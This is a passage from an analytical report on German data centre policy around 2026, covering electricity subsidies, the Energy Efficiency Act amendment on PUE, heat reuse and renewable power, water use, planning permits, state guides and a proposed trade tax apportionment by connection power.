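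To qualify, an industry must be on an EU list. According to a legal opinion for Bitkom by Christian Koenig of the University of Bonn (2026), the test requires trade intensity and electricity intensity to be at least 5 per cent each, and their product to be at least 2 per cent. The list does not explicitly include data centres.

Koenig argues that the Commission should include data centres anyway, because the protected industries depend on them. He warns that if data centres leave Europe, factories may follow to be close to computing power. This second claim is doubtful, because a steelworks can use a data centre in another country over the internet, and its energy costs, customers and suppliers matter far more to where it operates. The opinion also supports the position of the association that paid for it.

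If data centres were included, saving them 2 cents per kilowatt-hour on the 23 terawatt-hours they use in 2026 would cost €460 million a year, more than a third of the scheme's average annual budget. By 2030 the cost could exceed €700 million a year. The government would have to find more money or give the existing recipients less. Much of the aid would go to data centres in Frankfurt that are almost fully let and unlikely to close.

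Lower grid fees for data centres would shift costs to other customers, because grid operators have to recover their costs. The Bundesnetzagentur lists data centres among the new users whose growth is making grid capacity scarce and grid costs high, and warns that customers' willingness to pay has reached a critical point. New data centres can lower other customers' fees if they use spare capacity, because the same fixed costs are then spread over more consumption. This is more likely beside an old power station in Lusatia than in Frankfurt, where new demand often requires new lines.

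### How far price decides location

Béla Waldhauser, spokesperson for an alliance of digital infrastructure companies at eco, said in March that international competitiveness "hinges on the price of electricity". But most of the operators and experts in Borderstep's 2026 survey were more worried about grid connections. Frankfurt's data centres are almost full despite German electricity prices, and twelve data centre projects have just won offers of connections to the transmission grid.

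AI training is the easiest data centre work to move abroad, but electricity is a small part of its cost. At Lübbenau's cost per megawatt, the chips and other hardware in a 50 MW AI data centre would lose about €410 million in value each year. If power abroad were 5 cents per kilowatt-hour cheaper, the operator would save €22 million a year, about 5 per cent of that loss. It would lose about as much if its chips stood idle for three weeks while it waited for a grid connection. If two sites were ready at the same time, an operator would still choose the cheaper one, and a company training a model has few other reasons to choose Germany.

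Electricity matters more to colocation operators than to companies that also buy the computers in their data centres. At average German construction costs, the building and technical equipment for an average load of 50 MW cost about €840 million. Over 20 years, that is €42 million a year, compared with an annual electricity bill of €62 million. Operators usually pass this bill on to their customers, but many customers cannot easily move somewhere with cheaper electricity because they need to stay near Frankfurt's internet exchange or their own offices.

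A provider could run AI models for many German customers from northern Sweden, roughly 2,000 kilometres from Frankfurt. Light in a fibre-optic cable needs about 20 milliseconds for the round trip, a delay that a chatbot user would not notice. It would be too long for controlling a fast machine or keeping two data centres of a cloud region synchronised. Some customers also require their data to stay in Germany, whatever the price of power.

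Cheaper electricity would therefore probably help Germany meet its AI target more than its overall target, which depends mostly on cloud companies and colocation operators. The price relief would have to last well beyond 2027 to influence where companies build.

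## Loosening the Energy Efficiency Act

Germany's Energy Efficiency Act (*Energieeffizienzgesetz*), in force since 18 November 2023, limits how much electricity data centres may use for cooling and other overhead. It also requires new sites to reuse part of their heat and operators to buy renewable power. The government promised in its strategy to propose more practical rules in 2026, and the cabinet adopted a bill on 24 June. The Bundestag first debated it in September. No report of a final vote had appeared by early December, less than a month before the act's full renewable power requirement was due to take effect.

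### What the current act requires

The act covers data centres with a connection of at least 300 kW. Those that opened before July 2026 must reach an average annual PUE of 1.5 by July 2027 and 1.3 by July 2030. Newer ones have two years from opening to reach 1.2. Since the German average is 1.43, a typical existing site has to cut its overhead by about 30 per cent by 2030.

Sites that open from July 2026 must also reuse at least 10 per cent of the energy they consume, usually by passing on their waste heat. The minimum is 15 per cent for sites that open from July 2027 and 20 per cent for sites that open from July 2028. Sites that opened before July 2026 have no such quota.

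Since January 2024, operators have had to cover half of their electricity use from renewable sources. From 1 January 2027 they must cover all of it.

The industry has objected to these rules from the start. Bitkom's *Referentenentwurf Gesetz zur Beschleunigung der Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* (2026) argues that they go far beyond EU law and that no other German industry faces a comparable renewable power requirement. The claim about EU law is correct, because the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centres to report their PUE but does not limit it.

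### Why a half-empty data centre misses its PUE limit

Part of a data centre's energy overhead stays the same however busy the computers are. Transformers, backup power systems, pumps and ventilation use some electricity even when most racks are empty. A colocation operator has to provide the cooling and power capacity its customers have booked, but can't make them use that capacity.

Suppose a colocation site has room for 10 MW of computers. Its fixed overhead is 0.8 MW, and each megawatt of computing requires another 0.1 MW for cooling.

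| Power used by the computers | Overhead | Total | PUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 1.8 MW | 11.8 MW | 1.18 |
| 8 MW | 1.6 MW | 9.6 MW | 1.20 |
| 5 MW | 1.3 MW | 6.3 MW | 1.26 |
| 2 MW | 1.0 MW | 3.0 MW | 1.50 |

The building is the same in every row, but it meets the PUE limit of 1.2 only when customers use at least 8 MW. At 56 per cent utilisation, the average for German data centre capacity, its PUE would be 1.24. The site exceeds the limit when it uses the least electricity, so PUE is a poor measure of total consumption.

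Operators have some control over this. If the same company built two 5 MW halls and switched on the second only when the first was full, its fixed overhead would start at 0.4 MW, and its PUE with 5 MW of computers would be 1.18. This works when customers arrive one after another, but not when they book space in both halls and leave much of it idle.

Without a PUE limit, colocation operators would have less reason to save energy, because they usually pass the electricity bill on to their customers. At a site whose computers draw 10 MW on average, lowering the PUE by 0.1 saves almost 9 GWh a year. At the 14.1 cents per kilowatt-hour estimated for a large site in 2027, that would be worth about €1.2 million a year, but much of the saving would go to the customers.

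### Heat without a buyer

A data centre can heat homes only if a nearby heat network has enough demand. A 20 per cent quota would require a site with an average load of 50 MW to reuse about 88 GWh a year, enough to heat around 7,000 homes using 12 MWh each. Most of these homes need little heat in summer, but the data centre produces it all year.

Air from ordinary servers is usually around 30°C, but many heat networks need water at 70°C or more, so someone has to pay for a large heat pump as well as the pipes. New AI sites are better suited to supplying heat because their liquid cooling delivers warmer water.

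Places with spare grid capacity, such as former power station sites, are often far from dense housing. The federal government acknowledges in the strategy that large data centres have few possible locations, some without a suitable heat network. The current act exempts a data centre operator if the operator of a nearby heat network declines its heat, or if the municipality or a network operator agrees to build a network that could take enough heat within ten years. A data centre operator with no network nearby and no such agreement has no clear exemption.

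Tax is another obstacle. Many operators would give their waste heat away, but they owe tax even when they supply it for free. The government promised to look for a solution with the European Commission.

### From the January draft to the cabinet bill

The economics ministry was already working on the amendment before the cabinet adopted the strategy. The ministry draft, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Beschleunigung der Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* (Bundesregierung, 2025), is dated 1 December.

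The final strategy dropped the January draft's promise to base PUE limits on a building's design, a change eco had complained about. The government wrote only that the rules on heat should take account of missing networks. The ministry produced another draft of the bill on 9 April. In *Gesetz zur Beschleunigung der Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie*, a comment for the environmental research group Öko-Institut, Gröger (2026) defended the existing act as an important basis for saving energy in industry and data centres.

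The ministry's draft bill still contained a version of the design rule. A new data centre would have passed if its operator could prove it would reach 1.2 with its computers at least 80 per cent in use. The site in the example would have met this test exactly, even with half its racks empty. The cabinet dropped the clause and gave new sites four years to reach the limit in operation.

This gives most colocation sites time to fill up, and inspectors can check a meter more easily than a design calculation. It does not help a site that is still half empty after four years or loses a large customer later. On the day of the cabinet decision, Bitkom (2026) welcomed the bill as a partial correction but complained that negotiations between ministries had worsened the efficiency rules. Bitkom was probably referring to the missing clause.

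### The old and proposed rules

The cabinet bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Beschleunigung der Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* (2026), keeps the act's structure but relaxes most of its requirements for data centres.

| | Current act | Cabinet bill |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest site covered | 300 kW connection | 500 kW of installed computing equipment |
| PUE of sites opened before July 2026 | 1.5 from July 2027, 1.3 from July 2030 | 1.6 from July 2027, 1.4 from July 2030 |
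| PUE of newer sites | 1.2 within two years | 1.2 within four years |
| Heat reuse at newer sites | 10 per cent, rising to 20 per cent for sites opened from July 2028 | Same shares, within four years and with more exemptions |
| Renewable power | 50 per cent since 2024, 100 per cent from 2027 | 50 per cent since 2024, 100 per cent from 2030 |

The bill would make the heat quotas much weaker, although they look unchanged. An operator could avoid them by showing in a cost-benefit analysis that it has no reasonable way to connect to an existing or planned heat network. This would close a gap in the current act, but the operator could prepare the analysis itself. A connected site could also fall below the quota, and the bill sets no other minimum. A data centre could therefore comply by connecting to a network and supplying very little heat, and warming its own offices would also count.

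Two other changes would make heat reuse easier. The electricity that a heat pump uses to raise the temperature of waste heat would no longer count towards a new site's PUE, so an operator would not risk missing its PUE target by meeting its heat reuse target. Most exempt sites would have to leave room for heating equipment so that a town could connect them later.

The campaign group AlgorithmWatch (2026) warned that the amendment would raise energy use and widen the gap to Germany's savings target. This is correct, but the PUE changes would add little to that gap. AlgorithmWatch cites a forecast that Germany's final energy consumption will be 2,189 TWh in 2030, about 320 TWh above the target. Data centre computers used nearly 15 TWh in 2025. Even if all of them were in older sites that took full advantage of the weaker limit, the extra consumption would be about 1.5 TWh a year.

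The government expects the whole bill to save businesses €760 million a year, plus a one-time €2.9 billion. These sums include relief for many companies outside the data centre industry.

### The bill in parliament

The government sent the bill to the Bundesrat on 25 June as particularly urgent. Germany had missed the October 2025 deadline for putting the EU directive into national law, and the European Commission had opened infringement proceedings that could end in fines. The opposition called the plans a step backwards, according to Tageblatt's *Regierung lockert Effizienzregeln für Rechenzentren* (2026).

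On 10 July the Bundesrat (2026) asked for the 80 per cent clause to be restored. It argued that an economic downturn or a flexible grid connection could also leave computers idle through no fault of the operator. Flexible connections are a strong example because the government is promoting them. The Bundesrat also wanted heat supplied directly to a neighbouring factory or housing estate to count the same as heat fed into a network. This would suit rural sites, where a single large customer may be easier to find than a town-wide network.

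The Bundestag held its first reading of the amendment on the night before Friday 25 September, according to *Bitkom zur Novelle des Energieeffizienzgesetzes* (2026). That Friday, Bitkom (2026) demanded improvements, calling for workable requirements and rules harmonised across Europe. The Greens wanted efficient and sustainable data centres to receive grid connections first, according to the Bundestag's *Grüne verlangen Umsetzung der EU-Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* (2026). Because connections are scarce, priority access would be a stronger incentive than most fines. But grid operators would have to assess data centres before they are built, which brings back the problem of design PUE.

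Oder (2026) reported in *Anhörung zum Energieeffizienzgesetz* that environmental groups and industry disagreed sharply before the economic affairs committee's hearing in early October. Later that month, observers expected the Bundestag to pass the bill in November. If no new law is in force by 1 January 2027, operators will have to cover all their consumption with renewable power three years earlier than the cabinet intends.

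Missing that deadline may have few consequences. The bill lists fines for breaking the PUE and heat rules but none for breaking the renewable power rule. Federal inspectors would spot-check whether operators run an energy management system and report their data, but the bill does not require inspectors to measure a site's PUE themselves.

### What the new register shows

In mid-August 2026 the economics ministry published the first public register of German data centres, as the current act requires. Critics of the bill now have figures for individual sites.

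In *Wie die Bundesregierung die Regulierung von Rechenzentren aushöhlt*, a guest article on the digital rights site netzpolitik.org, Burtscher (2026) uses the register to argue for strict rules. He cites the federal environment agency's finding that just over a third of data centres already meet future PUE requirements. Another third of the individually listed sites have a PUE above 1.5. He concludes that ambitious limits are achievable, but that many operators will not reach them without legal pressure.

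The second group would have to improve by July 2027 under the current act, but the bill would spare those between 1.5 and 1.6 until 2030. Burtscher's figures do not separate colocation sites from companies' own data centres, so they can't show how many operators miss the limit because of their customers. Still, a third of sites is enough to suggest that many buildings could meet strict limits.

The industry reports an average PUE of 1.42, close to Borderstep's 1.43. Both figures are above the 1.4 that the bill would require from older sites in 2030, so even the weaker limit would force many operators to improve. Both are also well below the 2010 average of 1.8, which supports the industry's claim that efficiency was rising before the act existed.

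The register's data on heat give the industry less support. Existing data centres reuse just under 3 per cent of their energy. Older sites have no quota, so this figure shows how little operators reuse voluntarily, not that they are breaking the law. Jendrischik (2026), in *Abwärme Rechenzentren*, cites an estimate by the Fraunhofer ISI research institute that 80 TWh of heat worth €5.8 billion will go to waste by 2045. That values the heat at about 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the estimate leaves out the cost of heat pumps and pipes, the real loss would be smaller.

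The register is far from complete. Operators disclosed the names of 319 sites and reported another 166 anonymously. Burtscher compares this with an estimated 2,000 data centres that have to report, but that estimate includes sites of 100 kW or more, while the act applies only from 300 kW. The share of missing sites is therefore smaller than he suggests. Operators with poor figures may also be less willing to name their sites, which would make the named sites look better than the industry as a whole.

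The bill could make such comparisons harder. Operators would still have to publish data about their sites, except for business secrets. But unless the operator agreed, the authorities would have to aggregate and anonymise the data they receive before publishing it.

### Water

Operators can cool data centres by evaporating water. This takes less electricity than cooling with dry air and compressors, so it lowers a site's PUE. A strict PUE limit can therefore encourage operators to use more water, and neither the act nor the bill limits water use.

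In *Rechenzentren boomen* (2026), an investigation for the newsroom CORRECTIV, Kolb and two colleagues checked how many of the 319 named sites were in regions where authorities had restricted water use or called for people to save water in summer 2026. They found 109, about a third, across 22 regions.

Stuttgart had 13 of them, and three reported using a total of about 25 million litres a year. In Munich, one data centre of the Bavarian Academy of Sciences used about 100 million litres in 2025. All these figures come from the operators.

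The comparison shows where data centres and water shortages coincide, but not how much the data centres contribute to them. Some of the 109 sites may use hardly any water, and data centres cluster in large cities, where many other users also face restrictions. People in Germany typically use about 125 litres each a day at home. At that rate, the three Stuttgart sites use the same amount of water as 550 people, and the Munich site the same as 2,200. These amounts are small for cities of that size, but the timing matters more because evaporative cooling needs the most water on hot days, when supplies are tightest.

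The industry reports that 65 per cent of sites use no more than 0.1 litres of water per kilowatt-hour. At 0.1 litres, a data centre with an average load of 50 MW and a PUE of 1.42 would still use about 31 million litres a year, more than the three Stuttgart sites together. The 65 per cent is also a share of sites, not of water use, so a few large data centres among the other 35 per cent could account for most of the water. Local planners need figures for individual sites, which the bill would make harder to obtain.

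### Renewable power on an annual balance

Operators must match their electricity use with renewable power over a whole year, not hour by hour. The cheapest way is to buy guarantees of origin. The owner of a renewable power station receives one of these certificates for each megawatt-hour it produces and can sell it separately from the electricity. Many of the certificates used in Germany come from Norwegian hydropower plants that have been running for decades.

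Buying such a certificate has very little physical effect. The Norwegian plant would have produced the power anyway, and on a windless winter night the data centre still draws electricity from a grid that relies on coal and gas. At an assumed €2 per certificate, a site using 438 GWh a year would pay less than €0.9 million a year for certificates, about 1.4 per cent of its electricity bill.

A long-term contract with a new wind or solar park can do more, because the guaranteed income helps the developer obtain a loan. If the developer would not have built the park otherwise, the contract adds renewable power and cuts emissions. The park's output still won't match the data centre's demand hour by hour. Producing 438 GWh a year would take about 440 MW of solar capacity, which would generate several times the data centre's demand on a sunny afternoon and nothing at night. Batteries or a mix of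 wind and solar would narrow the gap but cost more.

The act treats an old certificate and a new wind park alike. Postponing the 100 per cent requirement to 2030 may therefore harm the climate less than critics fear and save the industry less than its complaints suggest. Covering the other half of this year's consumption of 23 TWh would take 11.5 million certificates, which at about €2 each would cost the sector about €23 million a year. According to the strategy, many operators can already buy fully renewable power on this basis. A rule requiring hourly matching or new power stations would reduce emissions more, but neither the act nor the bill contains one.

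### Gas engines where the grid is short

In one sentence of the strategy, the government mentioned companies' plans to generate some of their own power from fossil fuels, but neither supported the plans nor ruled them out. It promised talks between data centre operators and energy companies about long-term renewable contracts and on-site generation that also helps the grid.

A gas engine that turns 45 per cent of its fuel into electricity emits about 0.45 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. A site that drew all its 438 GWh from such engines would emit roughly 195,000 tonnes a year. The same electricity from the German grid would cause about 160,000 tonnes, based on the 2024 average of about 0.36 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. The real difference may be smaller, because a large new user on the grid can make coal and gas plants run more.

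Emissions depend heavily on how long the engines run. With a flexible grid connection, a site might need them only when the local grid is full. In the earlier example, covering the 30 GWh a year that such a connection could not supply would emit about 13,000 tonnes a year. A company that ran entirely on gas for years while waiting for a new line would emit many times more, and having paid for the engines, it would have less reason to switch to the grid.

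The bill requires operators to cover 100 per cent of their consumption with renewable electricity on an accounting basis, but does not specify whether they may use certificates to offset power from their own gas engines. If they may, a data centre could burn gas all year and still meet the requirement.

### EU ratings and minimum standards

The European Commission planned a package on data centre energy efficiency for 2026. The German government promised to press for an EU-wide rating scheme and minimum standards that take water use into account. Common standards would address Bitkom's complaint that German operators face stricter rules than competitors in neighbouring countries.

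In October negotiations were under way on a label that would grade energy efficiency from A to G, like the labels on refrigerators, and give information on water use. Burtscher criticises it for being voluntary. The label could still influence companies and authorities that compare data centres before renting space, especially if public buyers insisted on a good grade. But operators with inefficient buildings could decline to take part, so the label would not replace minimum standards.

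## Designating land and speeding up permits

Developers need permission to build as well as a grid connection. In the strategy, the government promised to work out which areas suit data centres best and to look for ways to speed up permits. It did not designate any land, contrary to some press reports. Its four main measures on land and permits are a concept, a guide, a review and a dialogue, and by early December 2026 there was no sign that the government had finished any of them. The largest legal change under way was a reform of the federal building code, which the coalition wants mainly to get more homes built.

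### How a developer gets permission

German planning law has no specific rules for data centres, so authorities judge each project individually, as the law firm Slaughter and May explains. They first check whether the land is suitable. A municipality's local development plan (*Bebauungsplan*) sets out what owners may build on their land. A data centre can go in a commercial area if its noise and exhaust fumes are low enough, and otherwise only in an industrial area. To avoid arguments over this, many towns create a special area for data centres.

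To adopt or change a plan, the council has experts examine its effects on noise, water, soil and wildlife. It then publishes a draft, considers comments from residents and authorities, and votes. This often takes two years or more.

A large data centre can rarely be built without a local development plan. In a built-up area, it must fit in with its surroundings. In the countryside, the building code favours "privileged" projects such as farms and wind turbines, but data centres are not among them. Most large projects on new land therefore depend on a council vote to adopt a plan.

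The developer also needs a building permit under state law, which takes up to about six months. The emergency generators need a separate emissions permit if they can burn fuel at a rate of more than 50 MW. Diesel generators turn roughly 40 per cent of their fuel's energy into electricity, so the threshold corresponds to about 20 MW of backup power. The authority has to consult the public, and the procedure takes about seven months if the application is complete. The authority can let construction start before it decides.

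Large generators also limit where a data centre can be built, because they require an emissions permit, and needing one is a key sign that a site is too disruptive for an ordinary commercial area. The courts have not settled how to classify data centres with such generators, so the outcome of a neighbour's lawsuit is hard to predict.

### Where the time goes

The order of these steps matters as much as how long they take. The table is based on the assumptions that a developer starts in January 2027, a new plan takes two years, construction takes another two, as in Lübbenau, and the grid connection is ready on time.

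| Procedure | Time until opening | Opening |
|---|---|---|
| New plan, then building permit, then emissions permit | 61 months | February 2032 |
| New plan, then both permits at once | 55 months | August 2031 |
| New plan and both permits at once | 48 months | January 2031 |
| Plan already in force, both permits at once | 31 months | August 2029 |

Building on land that a town has already planned for industry saves two years, compared with months for faster permits. Only the site with an existing plan opens before the end of 2030. Neither saving changes the opening date if the grid connection takes until 2032.

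The German government's strategy lists slow procedures as a weakness but gives no figures for their length. The government writes that the industry finds them too long, complex and varied, and that they are often not designed for large campuses.

### What the government promised

The most ambitious measure is a concept for preferred areas. The government wrote that designating particularly suitable land, and possibly marketing it, "could" make sense if special rules applied there, but it did not say which rules. It wants to develop the concept with grid operators, states, municipalities and business development agencies.

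Former power stations, mines and industrial plants are the main candidates for new data centres. They usually have some infrastructure, and reusing them saves open land. The government is looking for sites that are ready to use and where nobody else is likely to need the grid connection.

The second measure is a catalogue of criteria for choosing land, followed by a guide for municipalities. Before writing them, the government wants to evaluate local policies with the states and towns. The third is a "practice check" (*Praxis-Check*), in which the government and operators will go through planning law, building permits and the emissions rules for backup power. The fourth is a regular exchange of good practice with the states.

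In the strategy, the government promises to review the status of large generators and to change the law only where sensible and necessary. Slaughter and May overstate this as a proposal for new legislation to clarify that status. Ashurst's *Germany's national Data Centre Strategy* more accurately describes the permitting measures as taking stock, writing guidelines and identifying room for improvement.

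*Nationale Rechenzentrumsstrategie* (Hog and Frieser, 2026), a briefing for the law firm GÖRG, noted four months after the cabinet decision that the government had yet to develop the land concept and that the practice check would not itself change any law. It added that preferred areas need local support, a basis in regional planning and coordinated infrastructure, which much of Germany lacks.

The government's deadline for starting all the measures is March 2027. If it published the concept then and towns began drawing up new plans immediately, the first of these plans would be ready in spring 2029. Based on the durations in the table, data centres on that land would open in late 2031. The concept can therefore help meet the 2030 targets only on land where an industrial plan already exists or a town has nearly finished one.

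### Lübbenau as an example

The Schwarz Group's site in Lübbenau, where a lignite plant closed in the 1990s, shows what a former power station can offer developers. The table lists the site's features alongside what a developer typically has to arrange at an old power station.

| Need | Already there | Still to arrange | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Connection for an initial 200 MW | Capacity for later stages | Grid operator |
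| Transport | Two motorways and a railway nearby | Access for construction traffic | Town and road authorities |
| Water | The river Spree nearby | A supply that lasts through dry summers | Water authority |
| Land | Decades of industrial use | Soil tests and removal of old foundations | District |
| Planning | An industrial location | A plan that allows a data centre | Town council |
| Permits | – | Building permit | District |
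| | – | Emissions permit for the generators | State environment agency |

If diesel generators covered the full 200 MW, they would burn fuel at a rate of about 500 MW, ten times the threshold for an emissions permit.

A data centre cannot rely on the Spree for water as industry once did. Mining companies in Lusatia have long raised the river's flow by pumping groundwater into it from their pits, and this extra water will dwindle as the mines close.

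Problems with the site itself can also cause delays. Hog and Frieser advise buyers of such sites to check for contamination, other people's rights to use the land and listed buildings. Protected lizards and birds often settle on abandoned industrial land, so a developer may need a wildlife survey even if the site seems to have no wildlife worth protecting.

Lübbenau nevertheless did best in a Greenpeace ranking of 33 data centre projects above 100 MW. In *Rechenzentren im Greenpeace-Check*, Kuhn and Vargas (2026) scored each project from 1 (best) to 5 on twelve indicators. They rated none good and only two acceptable: Lübbenau (2.2) and a site in Nauen, west of Berlin (2.4). They want 16 projects halted until the developers thoroughly revise their plans, and consider another six unacceptable.

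The environment counts for half of the score, with an emphasis on renewable power and water use in dry regions. Governance and political effects together count for a third, so a poor grade doesn't necessarily mean the location is wrong. But the result for Lübbenau supports the government's preference for reusing industrial land.

Developers are already finding such sites themselves, so a federal list of addresses would add little. The government could help more by paying for soil tests or supporting towns that want to adopt a plan before an investor arrives. A small town may not want to pay to plan for a data centre that might never be built.

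### Bavaria

Bavaria has its own action plan for data centres. In autumn 2026, its government answered questions about the plan from three AfD members of the state parliament. The Bayerische Staatszeitung, a weekly newspaper on Bavarian politics, reported the answer.

Bavaria opened a contact point for data centre investors in October 2025. By the time of the answer, it had registered about 115 enquiries and plans. About 15 of these counted as concrete projects, though it was still unclear whether companies would build them. The state chancellery later put the number of enquiries at about 125. A contact point can save investors time, but many enquiries may come from companies comparing several locations.

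Bavaria has not set binding targets, because companies decide where and how much to build. Oskar Lipp of the AfD called the action plan political window dressing. His criticism is fair in one respect, since the economics ministry relies on outside studies instead of monitoring data centres itself and would struggle to show whether its policy works. According to those studies, Bavaria has about 420 MW of capacity in roughly 500 data centres. That is about 14 per cent of the national total for 2025, and doubling it would mean reaching 840 MW.

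According to the ministry, a company can complete an entire project, including the permit, in about six months under favourable conditions, but it can take several years if the energy infrastructure has to be extended first. Since a building permit alone can take six months, the figure probably applies to small or prefabricated data centres, or to existing buildings like the one Telekom reused in Munich, rather than to a 100 MW campus.

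The parliamentarians also asked which changes to the Bavarian building code would speed up standardised or modular data centres. The ministry answered "None." This seems a missed opportunity. If an authority could approve a standard design once, local officials would only have to check how it fits each site. Bavaria is concentrating instead on the grid, with a programme for faster substations and connections. That is a sensible priority, since the ministry regularly sees the grid as the main bottleneck, but the state could also change its building code.

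### Hesse and Brandenburg

Hesse and Brandenburg have written guides for municipalities that have to plan land for data centres. Hesse's *Leitfaden für Kommunen zur nachhaltigen Ansiedlung von Rechenzentren* (Hessisches Ministerium für Digitalisierung und Innovation, 2025) appeared six months before the federal strategy and has chapters on the municipality's role, cooperation between neighbouring towns and designating land. The federal government intends to build on Hesse's work in its own guide.

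In March 2026, working groups set up by the Hessisches Ministerium für Digitalisierung und Innovation (2026) recommended planning new sites together with power and heat systems from the start. Towns would include data centres in their heat plans and coordinate early with grid operators. This adds work before the council votes, but pipes are much easier to plan before the buildings are finished.

Brandenburg's business development agency, WFBB, commissioned the consultancy PwC to write a step-by-step guide to the process for town councils. The guide followed the federal strategy and is the first part of a continuing advice service for municipalities. Small towns need this help most because they have few planners and may negotiate with a global company only once.

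The quality of sites varies widely within both states. Kuhn and Vargas consider two projects acceptable, both in Brandenburg. Of the six they consider unacceptable, two are in Brandenburg, in Massen and Baruth, and four are in Hesse. The companies may have chosen these sites before the guides appeared, so the ranking is not a fair test of the states' advice.

Two state guides are already available, so a federal one would be most useful in states with little experience of data centres. *Lokale Strategien zum Umgang mit Rechenzentren gefragt*, an article from the German Institute of Urban Affairs (Difu), recommends that municipalities help shape the development early. A town that has already chosen suitable areas can negotiate about heat and water before a developer buys the land.

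### The building code reform

Federal law could speed up planning in every state. On 27 May 2026 the cabinet adopted a bill to digitalise and streamline the procedure for local plans and narrow the environmental assessment (Kriese 2026, *Die BauGB-Novelle 2026*). The bill would also introduce new deadlines and simplify public participation (CMS, *BauGB-Novelle Schnellere Bauleitplanung und mehr Digitalisierung*). Experts disagreed about the bill at a Bundestag hearing in September (Leersch 2026, *Unterschiedliche Bewertungen der Baugesetzbuch-Novelle*).

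In early December the coalition agreed on the reform, which it wants to apply from 1 January 2027 (Rhein-Zeitung's *Baurecht* (2026)). The reform would give housing priority throughout Germany. Data centres could benefit from faster planning, since most large ones need a council to adopt or change a local plan. But around Frankfurt, where housing developers want some of the same land, the priority for housing could make sites harder to find. It matters less at sites with no demand for housing, such as an old power station.

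The data centre industry had asked for more. In its April comments on the draft, Bitkom (2026) called for a fast-track procedure for plans tied to a single project, clear deadlines and the right to start other permit procedures early. It also wanted privileged status in the countryside for data centres that are important beyond their own town or closely tied to energy and grid infrastructure. eco went further and asked for privileged status for data centres in general.

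Deadlines and digital files would pose little risk to the public, provided authorities have enough staff to meet the deadlines. A narrower environmental assessment is riskier because noise from generators, water use and damage to habitats are easiest to avoid before construction. Many data centres are already in places where water runs short in summer. Hog and Frieser doubt that developers of large sites can shorten the procedures for emissions and species protection by much. An assessment can start while the developer is still waiting for a grid connection, so a thorough assessment need not delay the opening.

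Privileged status would save the most time, because a developer in the countryside would no longer need the council to adopt a plan. It would also take away much of the town's bargaining power. A council that can refuse a plan can insist on a heat pipe, quieter generators or a limit on water use, but without that power it would have to rely on the general legal minimum. Municipalities have a constitutional right to run their own affairs, including planning, and the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Städtebau- und Raumordnungsrechts* (2026) describes the building code as giving shape to that right.

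Bitkom's version is easier to defend than eco's, but almost any field beside a high-voltage line could count as "closely tied to grid infrastructure". If the privilege applied only to former power stations and other land that industry has already used, developers would save up to two years on those sites, and councils would keep control of open land.

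## Moving trade tax to the towns that host data centres

A town whose council has to adopt a plan for a data centre often gets very little tax in return, because under current law a company with several sites pays trade tax mainly where its employees work. In the strategy, the government promised to consider a different rule for data centres. In September 2026 the cabinet adopted a bill that would divide most of the tax according to electrical connections, starting in 2027. No report of a final vote had appeared by early December.

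### How trade tax works

Trade tax (*Gewerbesteuer*) is a tax on business profits that goes mainly to municipalities. The calculation has four steps:

1. The tax office determines the company's taxable profit. It starts from the profit for income or corporation tax and makes some adjustments, such as adding back a quarter of interest costs above an allowance.
2. It multiplies this profit by the federal base rate of 3.5 per cent. The result is the base amount (*Steuermessbetrag*).
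3. If the company has sites in several municipalities, the tax office divides the base amount among them. This is called apportionment (*Zerlegung*), and it normally follows the wages paid at each site.
4. Each municipality multiplies its share by a local multiplier (*Hebesatz*), which the council sets. At a multiplier of 400 per cent, the tax comes to 14 per cent of profit.

A company with only one site pays all its trade tax there. If it has sites in several towns, they share the base amount in proportion to the wages paid in each. Suppose an operator employs 450 people at its headquarters and 50 at a data centre in another town, all on the same pay. The host town receives 10 per cent of the base amount, even if the data centre earns all the company's money. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the parliament's research service, explain that host towns share in an operator's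 trade tax only to the extent that the data centre provides jobs.

### From a promise to a bill

The federal government had promised only to examine a special rule for dividing trade tax among towns, for companies whose only business is running data centres. Some press reports in March 2026 said instead that the tax would go to the host town. The later bill would not give the host town all of the tax.

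Two municipal associations had proposed such a rule for the Annual Tax Act 2026, but the government left it out. The finance ministry instead put it into a much larger income tax reform. The ministry's draft is dated 18 August (BDI und weitere Wirtschaftsverbände, *Einkommensteuerreformgesetz 2027*, 2026). The cabinet approved the bill on 2 September (*Kabinett beschließt Einkommensteuerreform*, 2026), and the Bundestag scheduled the first reading for 8 October (Hausding, *Erste Lesung des Einkommensteuerreformgesetzes*, 2026).

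The rule for data centres now depends on a dispute about other taxes. The Bundesrat, whose consent the bill needs, demanded changes to the taxation of pay supplements (Leersch, *Bundesrat verlangt Änderungen bei Zuschlagsbesteuerung*, 2026). At a finance committee hearing on 4 November, experts sharply criticised parts of the income tax reform (Leersch, *Sachverständige kritisieren die Einkommensteuerreform*, 2026). On 2 December Thomas Jarzombek of the CDU, a parliamentary state secretary in the digital ministry, was still promising towns a larger share of trade tax (Rhein-Zeitung, *Kommunen sollen an Steuern von Rechenzentren verdienen*, 2026).

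A short delay would do little harm. Trade tax for 2027 legally arises at the end of that year, so a law passed in early 2027 could probably still cover all of it.

The rule also depends on the unfinished amendment to the Energy Efficiency Act, which is to legally define a data centre. eco had asked the finance ministry to make clear in its draft that the definition was not yet law.

### The new formula

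Under the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Einkommensteuerreformgesetzes 2027* (2026), the tax office would apportion one tenth of the base amount by wages and nine tenths by the "non-redundant" electrical connection power of each site, which excludes a second line kept only as a backup. The tax office would count the maximum power in the operator's contract with the grid operator or electricity supplier, whether or not the site uses it.

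The rule would cover companies that exclusively run data centres with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment. It would apply to both existing and new sites, although *Kommunen sollen an Steuern von Rechenzentren verdienen* (2026), a dpa-AFX report on Jarzombek's announcement, mentions only towns with new data centres.

The government modelled the formula on the rules for wind farms, solar parks and energy storage. Like data centres, these installations take up land in one place and employ most of their people in another. In 2009, parliament introduced a special rule for wind power that gave a 70 per cent weight to the value of the equipment at each site. In 2021, it replaced this with a 90 per cent weight for installed capacity.

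Capacity is the better measure for data centres too. Equipment loses book value every year, so a town's share based on that value would shrink as the servers aged and jump when the operator replaced them. A site's connection power usually stays the same for years.

### One company under both rules

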